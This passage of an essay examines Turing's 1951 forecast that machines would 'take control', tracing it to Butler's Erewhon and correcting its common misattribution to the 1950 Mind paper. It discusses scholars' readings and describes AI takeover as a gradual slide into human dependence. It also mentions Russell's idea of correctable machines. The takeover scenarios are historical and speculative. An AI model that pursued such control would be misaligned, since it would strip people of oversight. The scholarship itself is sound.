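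Its fictional author begins with evolution. The earth was once a hot, lifeless ball where consciousness would have seemed impossible, yet it appeared. He argues that machines could likewise become more conscious than they are now, since a mollusc doesn't have much consciousness either. Machines have also advanced far more quickly than animals or plants. He fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are turning into something different. At present one train can warn another only if the second train's driver hears it, but he imagines machines that hear for themselves and have a language as intricate as ours. Turing's machines, which would talk to each other to sharpen their wits, would be well on the way to this.

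The author then considers the objection that machines will always be servants, because people get rid of machines that stop being useful. He answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If people lost every machine, and all knowledge of how to make more, he thinks they would be extinct in six weeks. He also argues that getting rid of useless machines doesn't keep people in charge, because those who use machinery profitably do best and those who neglect it suffer, so people keep improving the machines for their own advantage. The machines "serve that they may rule", and they bear no malice towards a man who destroys them provided he builds better ones. He wonders whether man might become a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

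The Erewhonians took his advice, but only after a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists used every available improvement in weapons and won. They then wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and treatises. They agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settled on after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. Butler also includes an opponent who regards machines as extra limbs that people have made for themselves. In a later preface, Butler traces a different view of machines in the novel to his second newspaper article on the subject, and says that it led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*.

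Control in "The Book of the Machines" thus means dependence. The machines never need to seize power, because people gradually become unable to live without them and spend more and more effort looking after them. Applied to Turing's argument, this explains how machines could take control, since people do the work for them. It also explains why people would in a sense consent, since each improvement benefits somebody. Motive matters less, because the machines need not be hostile.

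This sense of control fits what Turing had told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. He divided the people who would work with a planned computer into its "masters", who would write its instructions, and its "servants", who would feed it with cards. In time, he said, the computer would take over the work of both. The masters could be replaced because, once any technique became routine, someone could write instructions for the computer to do it, so this kind of takeover would happen one job at a time.

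Butler's *Erewhon* differs from Turing's lecture in two ways. Butler's machines can gain power without outthinking anyone, whereas Turing bases his forecast on machines becoming more intelligent than people. The takeover in *Erewhon* also never happens, because a writer predicts it and his readers destroy the machines first. Turing may have had only the prediction in mind, since he says that the novel mentions this way of taking control and doesn't say whether people could prevent it.

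A quotation that stops at "control" removes all of this. Readers have to imagine for themselves how the machines would take over, and today many will think of hostile robots suddenly seizing power. They also lose the reference to a satirical novel, so Turing sounds more solemn than he did in the lecture. A correct citation does not prevent the problem, since Information Age gives the right year for the talk but leaves out *Erewhon*.

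### How seriously did Turing mean it?

In his introduction to the lecture, Copeland calls Turing's closing vision "now hackneyed" and says it is no doubt "comic-strip stuff". He has a point, since Turing spends very few words on the takeover and the idea was already familiar from the press. The Oxford University Press blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s that warned of "the controlled monster" becoming "the monster in control" and of people reduced to "degenerate serfs".

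Copeland is less dismissive than his comic-strip remark suggests. In his next sentence he says that the images show Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny. Gonçalves quotes the remark without that sentence, and takes Copeland to be reading Turing's words as childish comedy. An argument isn't necessarily wrong because its imagery has become a cliché. Copeland does not examine Turing's argument or his reference to *Erewhon* in that passage.

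Proudfoot reads the line as "gentle mockery" of people's fears, with "a serious edge". Turing liked to joke about the subject. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, remembered that in Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Proudfoot finds the serious edge in Turing's remark that we should feel humbled, and thinks he almost welcomed this lesson in humility.

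However, Turing could mock frightened people and still think that what they feared might happen. The best evidence for this is the May 1951 broadcast, where he explains himself at greater length. Proudfoot quotes his line about the pig and the rat as a dry joke. It is funny, but Turing goes on to explain that nobody worries about those animals because we have lived with them for a long time without their intelligence increasing much, and we expect to be safe from them for several million years. "But this new danger is much closer," he says. He then declines to offer the customary "grain of comfort", a promise that machines could never imitate some particular human trait.

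The Oxford University Press post takes the ironic reading too far. It treats the mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that Turing was being ironic about the pig and the rat, but he mentions *Erewhon* in the lecture and the animals in the broadcast, where he never refers to Butler. The post also makes him sound calmer than he was by reporting only that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote". His words were "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

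The post also cites Turing's January 1952 forecast that it would be "at least 100 years" before a computer passed his test. Copeland shows that Turing was answering Max Newman, who had asked about a match with no questions barred. In the 1951 broadcast, Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century people would find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. The post concludes from the slow progress since 1952 that the time to plan for either disaster or utopia is far off. That conclusion has aged badly, since *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) argues that systems of the kind behind today's chatbots have already passed.

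Turing was not campaigning against AI in the broadcast either. He raises the danger while discussing "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, by which he means objections from people who dislike the idea, and he never asks anyone to stop work. He ends by hoping that trying to build a thinking machine will help us find out how we think.

Gonçalves offers the most ambitious reading in his 2023 study of Turing's irony. He reads the 1951 lecture as a utopian satire on intellectuals who guard their power, and finds the same argument in what Turing said and wrote each year from 1947 to 1951. The 1947 talk supports him well. In it, Turing warned that the computer's masters might refuse to let it take their jobs, and might protect themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report he wrote that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could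 have intellectual rivals, and that intellectuals have more to lose. The "Heads in the Sand" passage of 1950 and the end of the 1951 lecture make similar points.

This explains why Turing keeps teasing intellectuals, but it explains the take-control sentence less well. He speaks of "our feeble powers" in the lecture and of humiliation "as a species" in the broadcast, phrases that seem to include everyone. Gonçalves also suggests that Turing's machines, each educated by an individual, would help to distribute power more evenly in society. Turing never says so, and in the take-control sentence, power goes to the machines. From 1947 to 1951 he returns to the idea that machines will rival or replace people who think for a living, but he forecasts a takeover only in the lecture.

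Russell reads the sentence as a prediction that people will lose control. He thinks Turing was right to raise the concern, but wrong if he meant that doom was inevitable. The words "we should have to expect" support reading it as a prediction. Russell argues that doom is avoidable because the danger comes from machines that pursue fixed objectives. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. But Turing does not mention doom. Russell quotes him without the *Erewhon* clause, and a gradual slide into dependence might be humiliating, or even comfortable, without being a catastrophe.

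The two talks suggest that Turing meant the forecast and enjoyed the discomfort it would cause. He discusses machines surpassing us in both talks, and he was more serious about that than about the form their control would take, for which he relied on a novelist's description.

### What the wrong citation changes

A reader who believes the remark appeared in *Mind* will assume that Turing wrote it for philosophers and chose to publish it. It actually comes from a talk that his mother first published after his death, and nobody knows whether he would have kept the sentence in a journal version. The source doesn't affect how likely the forecast is to come true, but it does affect how strong the sentence is as evidence of his considered view.

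Citing the 1950 paper also changes the line's setting, making it look like a conclusion from Turing's case for thinking machines rather than a remark about what might follow if that case were right. The paper and the talk differ less in tone than their formats might suggest, since Gandy remembered Turing reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

The error matters most for the history of AI. Early researchers knew the 1950 paper, which The New Atlantis describes as a landmark almost from the start. Gonçalves notes that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon discussed "the Turing definition of thinking" in their 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. If the take-control sentence were in the paper, one could say that the founders of the field had read Turing's forecast and carried on regardless. But the sentence was not in print until 1959, so before then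 they could have known it only from the talk, a typescript or word of mouth. They could still have met the general worry in the newspapers, or in the paper's remark about man's "commanding position".

The misattribution also gives the 1950 paper an undeserved reputation as a warning, when it is mostly hopeful. It would not be quite right to call Turing's 1951 lecture the first warning either, since Butler had published his chapters on machines in 1872 and newspapers were printing their own warnings before the lecture.

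The wrong citation can also lead readers to reject a genuine quotation, because someone who looks for the sentence in *Mind* and doesn't find it may decide that it was made up.

The words are Turing's, and the wrong citation misdates them by only about a year. Nothing in his other writings suggests that he changed his mind in that year, and he had been saying since 1947 that computers might take over the work of their masters. Copeland, Proudfoot, Gonçalves and Russell disagree about what he meant by the sentence, and citing the lecture correctly would not settle their disagreement.
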